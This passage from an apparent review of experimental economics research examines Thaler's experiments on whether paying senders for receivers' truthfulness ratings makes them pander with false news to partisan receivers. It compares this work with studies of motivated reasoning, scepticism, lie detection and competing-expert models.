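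The subjects were not representative of social media users. They averaged about 34 years old, with about 15 years of education, and had to have completed at least 100 earlier studies on Prolific with an approval rate of at least 90 percent. People with that much practice may be quicker than most to work out how a payment rule rewards them. Someone who uses a site once a month also doesn't necessarily post political news regularly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the reward can increase lying than of how much it would increase lying on a particular platform.

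The most useful check uses only receivers with a prior of one half, who lean towards neither answer and so give a sender no existing belief to repeat. With this subset, Thaler found that the effects of the reward and the receiver's party were similar in size and statistical significance to those in the full data.

A sender may still suspect that two receivers who both state a prior of 50 percent hold different beliefs. Receivers could state their priors only in multiples of ten, so a Republican who said 50 might really have meant 54 and a Democrat 46. But rounding can create a gap of at most 10 points, and explaining the whole effect of party would take a gap of about 29 points. Senders might also think that receivers misreport their priors. If they expected people to exaggerate in favour of their own party, they would see a Republican and a Democrat who stated the same prior as closer together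 than their parties suggest, and the true effect of party would be larger than the estimate. Misreporting could explain away the effect only if senders believed that receivers greatly understate their partisan leanings.

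## Motivated reasoning, prior beliefs or second-guessing? Separating the explanations

When senders were paid for high ratings, they lied 7.1 percentage points more often to a misaligned receiver than to one who stated the same prior but whose party was aligned with the truth. Thaler thinks the senders expected receivers to engage in motivated reasoning.

A sender could have had other reasons to favour the receiver's party. She may not have fully believed the prior he stated, and so used his party as further evidence of what he thought. Or she may have expected him to suspect senders of slanting the news against his side, and therefore to discount unwelcome messages even without wishful thinking.

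Motivated reasoning, prior beliefs and second-guessing all lead to the same lies, but they have different implications for the theory. Truth-telling is an equilibrium with a Bayesian receiver whatever his prior, and a receiver who wrongly suspects senders might learn that he is mistaken. Truth-telling is ruled out as an equilibrium only if the receiver doubts bad news because it is bad.

### Reading the prior from the party

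Thaler checked how inaccurate the stated priors would have to be to explain the party effect. He added x points to the probability a receiver assigned to the true answer if the receiver's party favoured that answer, subtracted x points if the receiver was misaligned, and re-estimated the effect. It reached zero when x was 15. In that case, an aligned and a misaligned receiver who both said 50 percent would really have believed 65 and 35 percent. This 30-point gap is close to his simpler calculation that the receiver's party mattered as much as a 29-point change in the receiver's prior.

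Second-guessing requires less extreme assumptions if senders thought the stated priors were noisy rather than slanted. Suppose a sender estimates a receiver's real prior by averaging the one he states with the average for his party. She then reacts less to his statement, so a smaller gap between the parties can explain the same pattern of lies. On average, misaligned receivers rated the false answer 17.4 points more likely than receivers whose party favoured the truth did. For a gap of that size to explain the lies, she would have to give the party average a weight of about 62 percent and the receiver's own statement only 38 percent. That is a low weight for a statement in which he had a financial stake, though a sender who exaggerated the partisan divide could trust him more and still behave the same way. Thaler's calculation therefore makes second-guessing an unlikely explanation but doesn't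 exclude it.

### Suspecting the sender

Suspicion is harder to rule out in the main experiment. Suppose a Republican has a prior of 0.5 on the Texas question. He thinks senders always say "less than" when it is true, but also say it a quarter of the time when the true answer is "greater than", perhaps because, like the adviser in Morris's model, they don't want to look prejudiced. By Bayes' rule, he should rate a "greater than" message 1 and a "less than" message 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. He favours his party's answer by 20 points without wanting either answer to be true. Even knowing his exact prior would not help the sender detect this, because the prior reflects his beliefs about crime and not his suspicion of her.

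At the end of the main experiment, senders predicted how receivers with a prior of one half would rate messages that suited their party and messages that didn't. When senders chose messages for these receivers, the reward had almost no estimated effect on senders who predicted no gap between the two ratings, and the effect grew by about 2.4 points for every 10 points of predicted gap. This suggests that senders acted on what they expected of partisan receivers, although some may have adjusted their predictions to justify the messages they had already chosen. The predictions don't show whether senders expected wishful thinking or suspicion, because either expectation would lead them to predict a gap.

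### News that says nothing about its source

Thaler solved this with the design from his other paper, *The Fake News Effect*. He explains there that two people may disagree because they started with different beliefs, follow different media, or distort what they learn. The design removes the first two causes by fitting the news to each person's existing beliefs.

It begins by asking the receiver to guess a number, such as the crime rate in the Texas question. In the version that Thaler used with senders, the receiver earns 100 points minus the distance between his guess and the answer. Raising his guess by one gains him a point if the answer is higher and costs him a point if it is lower. He therefore does best to name the number that he thinks the answer is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, which is his median. (His points can't go below zero, so the rule works exactly only if he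 is sure that the answer is within 100 of his guess.)

A computer then tells him that the answer is greater than his guess, or that it is less. Suppose he thinks the source of this message is truthful with probability p. A truthful source says "greater than" when the answer is above his median, which has probability p × 1/2. A false source says it when the answer is below his median, which has probability (1 − p) × 1/2. After a "greater than" message, the probability that the source is truthful is therefore

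(p/2) / (p/2 + (1 − p)/2) = p,

which is what he thought before. The same is true of a "less than" message. The message may change his mind about the crime rate, but it shouldn't change his mind about the source. His median already reflects everything he has read and heard, however one-sided it was. If he still trusts the source more when it tells him what his party would like to hear, his prior can't explain it. Suspicion of a partisan sender can't explain it either, because the message comes from a computer.

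In the larger study, published in 2024 with about 1,000 participants, Thaler found signs of motivated reasoning on seven political topics, including gun laws, gender and income mobility. He argues that it helps explain polarization and overconfidence. The design can only detect distortion that happens when people receive the news. If a Republican's wishes have already raised his guess about crime, his median already reflects them, and he can still judge the messages like a perfect Bayesian.

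### Betting on other people's bias

In May and June 2021, a few months before the main experiment, Thaler ran an additional one that combined this design with senders. Fifty receivers went first. For each question, they gave a median and then saw both possible messages, knowing that one was true and the other false. They could pick the message they thought more likely to be true, which earned 100 points if right and nothing if wrong, or say that the two were equally likely, which always earned 55. A Bayesian would expect only 50 points from picking a message, so he should always say that the two were equally likely.

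On political questions, receivers said "equally likely" only 32.4 percent of the time. They picked the message that suited their party 38.4 percent of the time and the other message 29.2 percent of the time. The difference of about 9 points is statistically significant (standard error 4.2) and similar to the result of the larger study. Since receivers often chose the message that didn't suit their party, many of the picks must reflect noise, or wishes that Thaler coded backwards.

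For each question, he then found a median that at least one Democrat and one Republican had given. He showed it to 500 senders along with the correct answer, and each sender chose one of the two computer messages. She only sometimes knew the receiver's party. For each choice, 245 of the senders earned 100 points if the receiver had picked the same message, 50 if he had called the two equally likely, and nothing if he had picked the other. The other senders earned nothing from their choices. Receivers had already seen both messages, so a sender could not affect what they believed or earned. She was betting on what the receiver would believe, so choosing a false message deceived no one.

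The table compares the results with those of the main experiment, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Increase in false messages | Main experiment | Betting experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned receiver, compared with one whose party favours the truth (with the reward) | 7.1 (3.2) | 14.5 (4.5) |
| Misaligned receiver, compared with one whose party is hidden (with the reward) | 7.2 (2.3) | 9.8 (4.1) |
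| Effect of the reward, all political questions | 7.3 (2.6) | 7.8 (2.2) |
| Effect of the reward, misaligned receivers only | 10.7 (3.7) | 16.7 (3.6) |

The figure of 7.8 comes from a regression that adjusts for the question, the round and senders' characteristics. In his introduction, Thaler gives the overall effect of the reward as 8.5 points, or a 34 percent increase, without naming the specification. The gap between the two figures is small compared with the standard error. Without the reward, the receiver's party again made no significant difference.

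The party effect was larger in this experiment than in the main one, even though receivers had no human sender to suspect. If suspicion of human senders had caused the effect in the main experiment, it should have vanished here. I would not read much into the increase, since the questions differed and senders made one choice per question instead of eleven. But the experiment is strong evidence that senders will cater to a receiver's party without second-guessing.

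The evidence is weaker against the idea that senders use a receiver's party as a clue to her prior beliefs. The design guarantees that a Bayesian receiver finds the two messages equally likely, but senders may not understand this, although answering a sample question as a receiver first should have helped. A sender who reads "Republican" and thinks "Republicans believe crime is high" will choose the same message as one who expects wishful thinking. Even a careful sender might suspect that a Republican who gives the same number as a Democrat really believes something a little higher. She might also expect receivers to pick their party's message out of loyalty rather than belief. Thaler accepts that his results could include this kind of catering.

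Senders were also surprisingly reluctant to bet on false messages. The averages imply that those with the reward did so only about 40 percent of the time when the receiver was misaligned. Given how receivers chose in these cases, betting on the false message earned about 55 points on average, and betting on the true one about 45. The stakes were tiny. Only five of the 550 subjects received a bonus, so always betting on the party-friendly message was worth less than 8 cents on average. Some senders may have disliked choosing a false statement even when it couldn't mislead anyone. Others may have thought, like Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's students, that the truth is easier to believe.

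### Paying to learn the receiver's party

Senders who expect partisan bias should want to know the receiver's party. After the main rounds, all 500 senders played four more rounds with the reward. In each round, they chose between a slightly higher payment with a 50 percent chance of being able to tailor their message to the receiver's party, and a slightly lower payment with a guarantee that they could.

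On each political topic, 56 to 63 percent of senders chose to pay to learn the receiver's party. On neutral topics, where knowing the party should be of almost no use, fewer than half did. Thaler takes the majority on political topics as a sign that senders valued the information for its usefulness. But many senders also paid on neutral topics, perhaps out of curiosity or because they misunderstood the offer. The 17.7-point difference between political and neutral topics is therefore a better measure of how many wanted the information for a political reason.

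In two of the four rounds, senders could use the receiver's party whatever they had chosen, so Thaler could compare senders who had the same information but had valued it differently. Those who had been willing to pay for it chose false messages 40.6 percent of the time, and the others 30.1 percent. People who are readier to choose a falsehood have more use for knowing the receiver's party, so this difference doesn't show that the information caused the false messages.

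Better evidence comes from the earlier rounds, where chance decided whether senders learned the receiver's party. Learning it made senders with the reward 6.5 percentage points more likely to choose a false message (standard error 2.9). The total could have stayed the same, since senders also learned when a receiver would welcome the truth. The size of the increase is uncertain. The party effects in the table imply an average increase of only 2 or 3 points (9.8 points more false messages for misaligned receivers and 4.7 points fewer for the rest). Still, the result suggests that when a platform tells people more about their audience, they may use the knowledge to be less truthful.

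### The dispute over motivated reasoning

Senders expected receivers to reason politically, but researchers disagree about how much people really do. The main difficulty is that people who think something is likely because they want it to be true respond to new information much like people who think so because of real evidence. Andrew Little, a political scientist, set out this problem in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (2021), and Little and Nunnari restate it in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (2025).

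Suppose a receiver's prior on the high answer is 0.5, but his wishes triple the odds he gives it. If he hears "high" from a source that is right four times in five, his belief in the high answer becomes 0.92. If he hears "low", it becomes 0.43. A Bayesian receiver with no wishes and a prior of 0.75 would end up with the same beliefs. Further messages will not distinguish the two receivers either, provided the first one's wishes triple his odds only once and not with every message. Little and Nunnari think almost no design could detect this kind of bias. They also think it does less harm in the long run, because people who have it still converge as evidence accumulates.

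Many experiments are open to the simpler objection that what looks like bias may be rational use of prior beliefs. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) discuss a standard design called outcome switching, in which subjects read about a study whose methods are always the same but whose conclusion either suits their politics or doesn't. Even an unbiased subject may rate the study higher when he agrees with its conclusion. Suppose he is 80 percent sure of a conclusion, and thinks that half of all studies are sound and the other half are no more accurate than a coin flip. By Bayes' rule, he should give a study a 62 percent chance of being sound if it agrees with him and 29 percent if it doesn't. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) similarly point out that discarding information far from one's prior may be rational.

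Thaler's median design meets this objection, and Little and Nunnari call it a particularly sharp test. But they complain that real news rarely tells people whether the truth lies above or below their own guess. They wanted a test that works with ordinary political information, so they based it on the order in which people receive that information. A Bayesian who learns two facts should end up with the same belief whichever comes first. Someone who filters information to suit his party can start filtering only once he knows which side his party is on.

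In their first study, 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans judged six real ballot proposals, such as Colorado's 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show some participants two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, and show others the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the proposal. They saw the endorsements and the argument in random order.

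Participants showed the usual signs of motivated reasoning. They rated arguments that fitted their prior opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and an endorsement from their own party rather than the other party raised their support by about 12 points. But the endorsement did not matter more when it came first. The estimated difference was −0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.9, so putting it first is unlikely to have added more than about 1 point to its effect.

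Little and Nunnari's second study, also with 1,500 people, replaced the endorsements with a writing task. Participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposal and earned a bonus if their argument was persuasive. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposal, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, arguing for the proposal instead of against it raised final support by 7.1 points. Learning it beforehand increased this effect by another 4.7 points (standard error 1.3). Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than people think and may arise mainly when people are arguing.

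This is good evidence that people's reading is more slanted when they have a case to make. The first study is less damaging to Thaler. Its test assumes that people don't reconsider an argument once they learn where their party stands. Little and Nunnari think people mostly don't, but it would be easy to do with an argument of three or four sentences. The researchers also needed proposals without a clear party label, whereas Thaler chose questions on which partisans already had a favourite answer. A Republican knows which crime rate suits his side without an endorsement. We can therefore learn little from the null result about subjects like immigration.

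A European study found a much larger gap, but defined it more broadly. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the UK a news quiz of 16 two-choice questions, mostly about immigration, climate change, science and inequality. Within each political topic, half of the correct answers suited one side and half suited the other. The researchers inferred each person's views from a separate opinion survey. People were right 18 percentage points more often when the correct answer agreed with their views. When it conflicted with them, they were right only about 40 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

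Cefala and colleagues call this gap motivated reasoning, but say that biased priors would produce the same results in their model. They take no position on how much each contributes. The 18 points therefore include ordinary differences in belief, which Thaler's design removes, so they are not comparable with his 9 points.

Participants then took the quiz again with a hint that was right 75 percent of the time. They were less willing to give up an answer that suited their views when the hint contradicted it. The researchers conclude that people discount unfavourable news, so one-sided media can't be the main explanation for their opinions. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. A Bayesian who was 80 percent sure of his answer would still be 57 percent sure after a contrary hint and should keep it, while one who was 60 percent sure would fall to 33 percent and should switch. To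 save time, the survey didn't ask how confident people were in each answer. If they were more confident in the answers that suited them, they would keep those answers more often even if they weighed the hint correctly.

On balance, Thaler's median design is the most convincing of these tests for the kind of bias in his model, because it fixes the prior and uses questions that partisans care about. The bias it finds is real but modest, and there is still only weak evidence that it affects how people read ordinary news.

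### If senders overestimate the bias

Thaler's main results about senders would hold even if receivers had no bias. He assigned the reward at random, so its effect on lying doesn't depend on why receivers believe what they do. In his model, a sender acts on the λ she expects, so she may lie about bad news to a Bayesian who would have believed the truth.

With receivers like this, however, truth-telling could be an equilibrium at any γ if senders knew what receivers were like. Senders would lie because they were cynical about receivers, which better information might correct, and not because receivers demanded comforting news. In both experiments, senders predicted larger partisan gaps than receivers showed.

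Senders' beliefs about how biased receivers are might be more accurate outside the laboratory. Thaler's receivers only had to judge messages, but people who follow political news on social media often argue about it too, and Little and Nunnari's second study suggests that arguing makes people more biased. A sender who formed her opinion of partisans by watching them argue online could be too cynical about survey participants but roughly right about her usual audience.

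Senders who learned that receivers had no bias would still have some reason to pander, because a Bayesian receiver who doesn't fully trust a sender finds a surprising true message harder to believe than a false one that fits their prior beliefs.

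## What senders and receivers get wrong about each other

A receiver who knows that a sender earns money from his rating can allow for this when he reads her message. Thaler's receivers were well placed to do so because they had played both roles in the practice round and were told in every later round what their sender stood to gain. If they had trusted senders paid for their ratings less, especially when the news was welcome, those senders might no longer have earned more by lying.

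### Receivers who overlook the reward

Receivers rated rewarded senders 0.3 percentage points higher than unrewarded ones (standard error 1.2), although the reward made senders 7.3 points less truthful. When a message went against the receiver's party, ratings were 1.1 points lower with the reward (standard error 1.8). Thaler compares this with the 10.7-point increase in lying to misaligned receivers. The comparison is not quite right, because a lie to a misaligned receiver favors his party, so receivers should have lowered their ratings of messages that favored their party. Together, the two rating differences imply that they did not.

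One possible explanation is that receivers suspected rewarded senders but still rated them generously to earn them money, even though receivers earned most by rating honestly. At the end of the experiment, receivers also estimated how truthful senders had been and answered survey questions about what had guided senders' choices. Generous answers to these questions could not benefit senders, yet the reward made no significant difference to receivers' answers. Senders with the reward, however, said they had relied less on the truth and more on the receiver's party than senders without it said they had.

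Inattention doesn't fit well either. Receivers rated political messages from members of their own party 6.0 points higher (standard error 0.8), and senders were 5.0 points more truthful towards their own party. So receivers read the on-screen information about the sender and used it well. They could still have noticed the sender's party and skipped the line about money. The design made this easy, because the party could change from round to round but the payment rule stayed the same. A receiver who met only rewarded senders had to imagine how they would have behaved without the reward. Someone who saw both kinds of sender side by side might have done better.

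These receivers were not trusting, though Thaler calls them naive. The table compares their average ratings of rewarded senders with the ratings Bayes' rule implies for a receiver who knows how often senders lie. Before seeing a message, that receiver puts the probability that his party's answer is true at 58.7 percent, the average prior. Thaler's estimates imply that rewarded senders lied roughly 33 percent of the time when the truth was unwelcome and 26 percent when it was welcome. Unrewarded senders lied about 21 percent of the time in both cases.

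| | Welcome message | Unwelcome message |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rating, rewarded senders | 60% | 49% |
| Bayesian rating, rewarded senders | 76% | 64% |
| Bayesian rating, unrewarded senders | 84% | 73% |

Receivers distrusted all senders too much and missed the difference between rewarded and unrewarded senders. Taking 7 points off the ratings of rewarded senders would have made those ratings less accurate. Receivers would have done better to trust rewarded senders more, and unrewarded senders even more than that.

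Discounting every message equally wouldn't make senders more honest. A sender compares the rating she expects for a lie with the rating she expects for the truth, and if both fall by 7 points, her choice stays the same. Receivers would have to discount welcome messages more than unwelcome ones, which requires knowing which way senders lie as well as how often. A receiver who had a prior of one half and knew the lying rates above would rate a welcome message 69 percent and an unwelcome one 72 percent, so a sender who expected this would have no reason to lie to him. But the receiver in the table leans towards his party's answer, and he still rates the welcome message 12 points higher after allowing for everything he knows about the sender. Better-informed receivers could therefore remove only part of the temptation to lie.

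### Senders who expect too much bias

Senders made a different mistake. Those who were rewarded overestimated the gap between receivers' ratings of welcome and unwelcome messages. When Thaler asked them how receivers with a prior of one half would rate messages, they expected a gap of 30 points (standard error 3). The actual gap in the ratings they received was 11.4 points (standard error 2.3).

These figures probably understate the error. The prediction was about receivers who leaned neither way, but the 11.4 points come from all receivers, who on average already favoured their party's answer. Thaler reports that the gap is much smaller, though still positive, after he controls for priors.

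Lying to a misaligned receiver therefore did benefit senders on average, but much less than they expected. A sender who expects to gain 30 points lies whenever her honesty preference τ is below 0.30γ. If she expected the actual average gain of 11.4 points, she would lie only when τ was below 0.114γ. Senders with τ between these two limits lie, but would not if they knew how receivers reacted. A lie that determined a sender's bonus would add about $10 to it on average, instead of the $27 senders expected.

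A sender gains even less by always pandering. If the truth suits the receiver's party half the time, then with the actual ratings an honest sender would average about 54.6 percent. A sender who always sent the message that suits the receiver's party would average 60.3 percent, gaining less than 6 points by lying on half the questions.

Receivers differed in ways these averages don't show, and senders could see each receiver's prior. Thaler concludes that senders would have earned more if they had considered priors more and politics less. He doesn't claim to know how much lying would have been best for them overall.

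In the betting experiment, senders' predictions were much more accurate. They expected receivers to pick the message that suited their party 42.3 percent of the time and the other message 29.8 percent of the time, a gap of 12.5 points. The actual gap was 9.1 points. With only 48 receivers in that comparison, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. The evidence that senders are too cynical therefore comes mainly from the primary experiment.

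The prediction of 30 points may also have been partly careless, because a guess more than 10 points off earned nothing, so a sender who was far off had no reason to get a little closer. But these senders also acted as if party mattered as much as a 29-point change in the receiver's prior. They couldn't discover their mistake during the experiment because they didn't learn how receivers had rated them.

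### When scepticism hurts

Thaler's questions were about politics. Two other experiments tested whether receivers are easier to mislead about something more personal, their own intelligence.

Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, ran their experiment online with 464 people, mostly students in Berlin. Everyone took an intelligence test, and then half became senders and half receivers for ten rounds. In each round, the computer ranked the receiver against four other people who had taken the test. The sender saw the rank and sent the receiver a message about it. She could be vague but could not lie. If he had come third, she could say "third" or "first, second or third", but not "first or second". The receiver then guessed his rank and earned more the closer his guess was.

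Suppose the sender earns more when the receiver guesses a better rank. If she says "first, second or third", he should conclude that he came third, because otherwise she would have said something more flattering. Now suppose she earns more when he guesses a worse rank. If she says "third, fourth or fifth", he should also conclude that he came third. Scepticism therefore leads him to the worst rank she mentions in the first case and the best in the second. In control groups, the rank came from a random number and meant nothing. Senders never knew what the ranks measured, so they could not tailor their messages to receivers' vanity.

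Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess after a vague message from 0 to 1, where 1 is the fully sceptical guess. When senders wanted receivers to guess a good rank, the average score was 0.58 for random numbers and 0.11 lower for intelligence. When senders wanted receivers to guess a bad rank, the average was 0.64 for random numbers and not significantly different for intelligence. Receivers were therefore less sceptical when the sceptical conclusion was hurtful, but not more sceptical when it was pleasant. Scepticism fell most when the sceptical guess was fourth or fifth place. The published version of *Motivated Skepticism* (2025) reports the same two main results.

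Lack of scepticism cost receivers money whether the message was about a random number or their own intelligence. When the flattering sender was describing a random number, they earned an average of €1.19 less per game than they would have with the sceptical guess. When she was describing their intelligence, they earned €1.35 less. Each game paid between €1 and €5. Most of the loss therefore came from poor strategic reasoning, and self-regard added a little.

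Even that small addition may not be wishful thinking. People who have just taken a test have an opinion of how they did, which people given a random number lack. That opinion shouldn't matter to receivers who reason all the way to the sceptical conclusion, but many didn't reason that far. Hagenbach and Saucet found that receivers who thought they had done well were less sceptical of flattering senders. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary use of a prior, a problem that Thaler's median design avoids.

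In *The ego is no fool*, Burro and Castagnetti (2024) measured what receivers believed about their rank before they heard from a sender. All 317 receivers, in Lima, took an intelligence test. Some were given a rank based on their score, and others a rank drawn at random. Without being told the rank, each receiver said how likely they thought each one from 1 to 10 was. Each then played one game, in which they had to guess their rank after a sender who knew it claimed any rank, true or false. The sender earned more from good guesses in some groups and from bad guesses in others, and both players knew which applied to them.

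When senders gained from good guesses, a message better than the receiver expected moved his guess by about 2 ranks, almost exactly the same amount whether the rank measured intelligence or luck. Bad news from senders who gained from bad guesses also had much the same effect in both cases. Burro and Castagnetti conclude that people who want to think well of themselves don't forget what the sender stands to gain.

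The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Burro and Castagnetti calculate that they could reliably have detected a difference of 0.71 ranks between the average guesses of people judging their intelligence and people judging a random rank. But the relevant estimate is how much further good news moves people when it flatters them, and its standard error is about 0.6 ranks. The data are compatible with flattery adding a full rank to the effect of good news. Hagenbach and Saucet's receivers became about a fifth less sceptical when scepticism was painful. The same proportional change in Lima would be about 0.4 ranks, which the experiment would probably not have detected.

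The two studies therefore don't really contradict each other, though the difference between their games may matter too. A vague message that must contain the truth lets the receiver choose the reading he likes best. In Kunda's view, wishful beliefs need some justification, and a bare claim from someone who profits from it provides less. Thaler's political messages are also bare claims, but his senders don't profit from a particular answer. A receiver who considers only whether the sender gains by saying that crime is high or low will therefore find no reason to be suspicious.

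### What does she expect me to believe?

To see the danger in Thaler's game, a receiver has to think about what the sender expects him to believe. Grabova, Nielsen and Weizsäcker (2023), in *Attempting to detect a lie*, tested whether people can do this when the sender's motive is obvious. A computer picked table A or table B, and the sender told the receiver, truthfully or not, which one it had picked. The receiver then chose a table, earning €12 and leaving the sender €4 if he chose the right one, with the amounts reversed if he chose the wrong one.

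The 251 participants also guessed what the other player would do and what the other player expected of them, and earned money for accurate guesses. A receiver who thinks the sender expects him to trust her should expect a lie and not follow her message. If he thinks she expects distrust, he should follow it.

Receivers were more likely to follow the sender's message when they thought she expected trust. Of those receivers, 72 percent followed it, compared with 60 percent of those who thought she expected distrust. Senders did exploit trust when they expected it. Of those who thought the receiver would probably follow the message, 42 percent lied, compared with 25 percent of those who thought he probably wouldn't. The result for receivers is only a modest correlation, and it may arise because trusting people assume that others can see they are trusting. But Grabova and colleagues point out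 that receivers who assumed this should still have expected the sender to take advantage of them, and these receivers tended to expect the truth.

The result suggests a different explanation of why Thaler's receivers ignored the reward. In his model, receivers err because they think senders consider them nearly unbiased. But Grabova and colleagues' receivers were about right, on average, about what senders expected of them. They guessed that senders put the chance of being trusted at 53 percent, and the true average was 50. They failed to work out what a sender with that expectation would do. Thaler's receivers may likewise have known that senders thought they were biased without concluding that a reward would lead to more lies.

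Thaler doubted that receivers reason less well than senders, since he assigned the roles at random. But random assignment doesn't rule this out, because the role itself may affect how people think. In Grabova and colleagues' experiment, everyone eventually played both roles, and the beliefs people stated as senders were still more consistent with each other than those they stated as receivers.

Receivers were too suspicious here, as in Thaler's experiment. Two-thirds of senders told the truth, but receivers on average thought the chance of this was only 55 percent. Receivers would have done best to follow every message, even though the sender earned more whenever she misled them.

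### Senders who forget the receiver

Senders do not always think about the receiver either. Ballyk (2025), in *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, studied senders who want to help a receiver who has good reason to doubt them. The receiver earns $16 for the best of three options in a row, $13 for one next to it and $10 for one two places away. He starts with option 1, which has a 45 percent chance of being best, while option 3 has only a 20 percent chance. He gets a recommendation, which he can accept or reject. One time in three it comes from a sender who knows the best option and earns the same as he does. Otherwise it comes from a computer that always recommends option 3.

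A receiver who hears "3" is probably hearing from the computer, so he should stay with option 1. If he hears "2", he knows a person sent it and should accept. A sender who knows that option 3 is best should therefore recommend option 2. If she tells the truth, a wary receiver keeps option 1 and they both earn $10, but if she tells the white lie, they both earn $13.

About 70 percent of receivers were wary in this way. Yet only 21 percent of senders adapted to them in the first round, while 63 percent always named the best option. After every round, senders learned how their receiver would have responded to each recommendation, but by round 20 only 45 percent had adapted.

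Ballyk then added a round in which senders chose a recommendation for each way the receiver might respond. When the receiver would accept "2" and reject "3", 78 percent of senders chose correctly. So most could work out the answer and had no strong objection to the white lie. Ballyk attributes the earlier mistakes to a failure of contingent thinking, meaning that people don't focus on the circumstances in which their choice matters. A gentler prompt also helped a separate group, in which senders had to predict receivers' behaviour before four of the rounds. The share who adapted was 36 to 84 percent higher than in the same rounds of the main experiment.

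This helps explain why Thaler's senders adapted to receivers and most of Ballyk's did not. Thaler's senders saw the receiver's prior or party, and often both, when they chose a message. The instructions also reminded rewarded senders to choose a message that the receiver would find truthful. They were in a similar position to senders in Ballyk's extra round, who had to consider each kind of receiver separately. Without such prompts, people would probably pander less than Thaler's senders did. Ballyk's senders hurt themselves and their receivers when they forgot to think strategically, but in the rating game a sender who forgets her audience may tell the truth. A website that keeps showing people who follows them and what those followers liked may remove this accidental protection against pandering.

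Ballyk's receivers did much better than Thaler's at allowing for an unreliable source. They knew exactly what the computer would do and how often they would hear from it. Thaler's receivers knew only what the sender would earn and had to work out how this would change her behaviour. Telling receivers how often rewarded senders lie, and in which direction, would probably help them more than telling them about the reward.

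## Can a different rating rule restore honesty?

Under Thaler's main reward rule, a sender's pay depended on how truthful one receiver found one message. This makes pandering easy because she has only one person to please and often knows his political party. Under other rules, she might gain less from telling receivers lies they want to believe.

### Competing to be the more truthful sender

Thaler tested one alternative with another 126 senders, each of whom had a rival who answered the same questions. For each question, the receiver judged which of the two told the truth more often over the whole experiment, once for the case where their messages matched and once for the case where they differed. A sender earned more when the receiver thought it more likely that she was the more truthful of the two.

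The table compares this reward with the main one, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Paid for each rating | Paid to beat a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in false messages over unrewarded senders, all political questions | 7.3 (2.6) | 2.7 (3.7) |
| The same, misaligned receivers only | 10.7 (3.7) | −0.5 (5.1) |
| Extra lying to misaligned receivers, compared with those whose party favours the truth | 7.1 (3.2) | 1.2 (2.8) |
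| Extra lying to a receiver who is sure of the false answer, compared with one who is sure of the true answer | 24.8 (5.3) | 16.7 (4.3) |

Competition had no significant effect on truthfulness. The receiver's party influenced senders less than it did under the main reward, but they still lied much more often to receivers who already believed the false answer. Thaler concludes that people respond more to a reward for making a particular message look truthful than to a reward for looking truthful in general.

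The estimates are too noisy to establish that competition is safer. They are compatible with anything from about 5 points fewer false messages to 10 points more, which includes the 7.3-point increase under the main reward. The two party effects differ by 5.9 points, with a standard error of about 4.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even if the difference is real, competition may not have caused it, because the new rule also made each message matter less. In the Texas example, a sender gained 13 points by saying "less than" to a receiver with a prior of 0.6 on that answer. Suppose the receiver now compares two senders who each tell the truth four times in five. When they disagree, their messages cancel out, and he gives the sender who said "less than" a 0.6 chance of being right. But because there are eleven questions, being right on one where her rival was wrong gives her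 only about a 0.71 chance of being more truthful overall (counting a tie as half a win). He therefore puts her chance of being more truthful overall at about 0.54, compared with 0.50 if the two had agreed. Saying "less than" now gains her 4 points instead of 13. A smaller payment for individual ratings might have reduced the lying just as much.

### A judge who has to choose

Theory gives a better reason to think competition might help. Hörner and Onuchic study a judge who has to choose between two speakers. The state is a number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. One speaker is an expert who knows the number, and the other is a quack who knows nothing about it. The judge can't tell which is which, but he has a rough idea of the number. Both speakers name a number at the same time, and the judge then tries to pick the expert. Each speaker just wants to be picked.

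Suppose the judge's own estimate is 0.8 and can be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction. The true number can't be higher than 1, so it must be between 0.3 and 1. If one speaker says 0.9 and the other says 0.1, the judge knows the second is the quack. If they say 0.9 and 0.5, either could be right.

In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random from the whole range. The quack's claims then have the same overall distribution as the expert's. When both claims fit the judge's estimate, each speaker is equally likely to be the expert, so the judge loses nothing by picking either one.

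How he breaks these ties matters a great deal, though. A claim near the middle of the range is the most likely to fit his estimate, so if he tossed a coin whenever both claims fitted, the quack would pander to him by always saying 0. He can prevent this by favouring the claim further from the middle. In one version of the rule, he would break a tie between 0.9 and 0.5 in favour of the speaker who said 0.9 about 80 percent of the time. The table shows how this affects the quack's chances when the expert is truthful.

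| Quack's claim | Chance that it fits the judge's estimate | Chance of being picked if he tosses a coin | Chance of being picked if he leans towards extreme claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 22% | 21% |
| 1 | 25% | 13% | 21% |

Once the judge leans by the right amount, every claim is equally good for the quack, who knows nothing, so he has no reason to pander. The expert knows that the truth is certain to fit, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that she can't do better than to report it. With this much noise, the judge identifies the expert for certain 58 percent of the time and picks her 79 percent of the time overall. No other equilibrium gives the judge a better chance of picking her, and he couldn't improve on it by committing to a different rule in advance or by arranging a more elaborate debate.

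A truthfulness rating can't reproduce this. If the judge stated the probability that each speaker was the expert, and each speaker's payoff equalled that probability, both would earn 0.5 whenever both claims fitted, which for the quack is the same as a coin toss. The judge can favour the surprising claim when choosing between the speakers, but not when rating them honestly. This is why the result differs from the single-sender reputation models, where the expert's payoff depends directly on what the evaluator believes.

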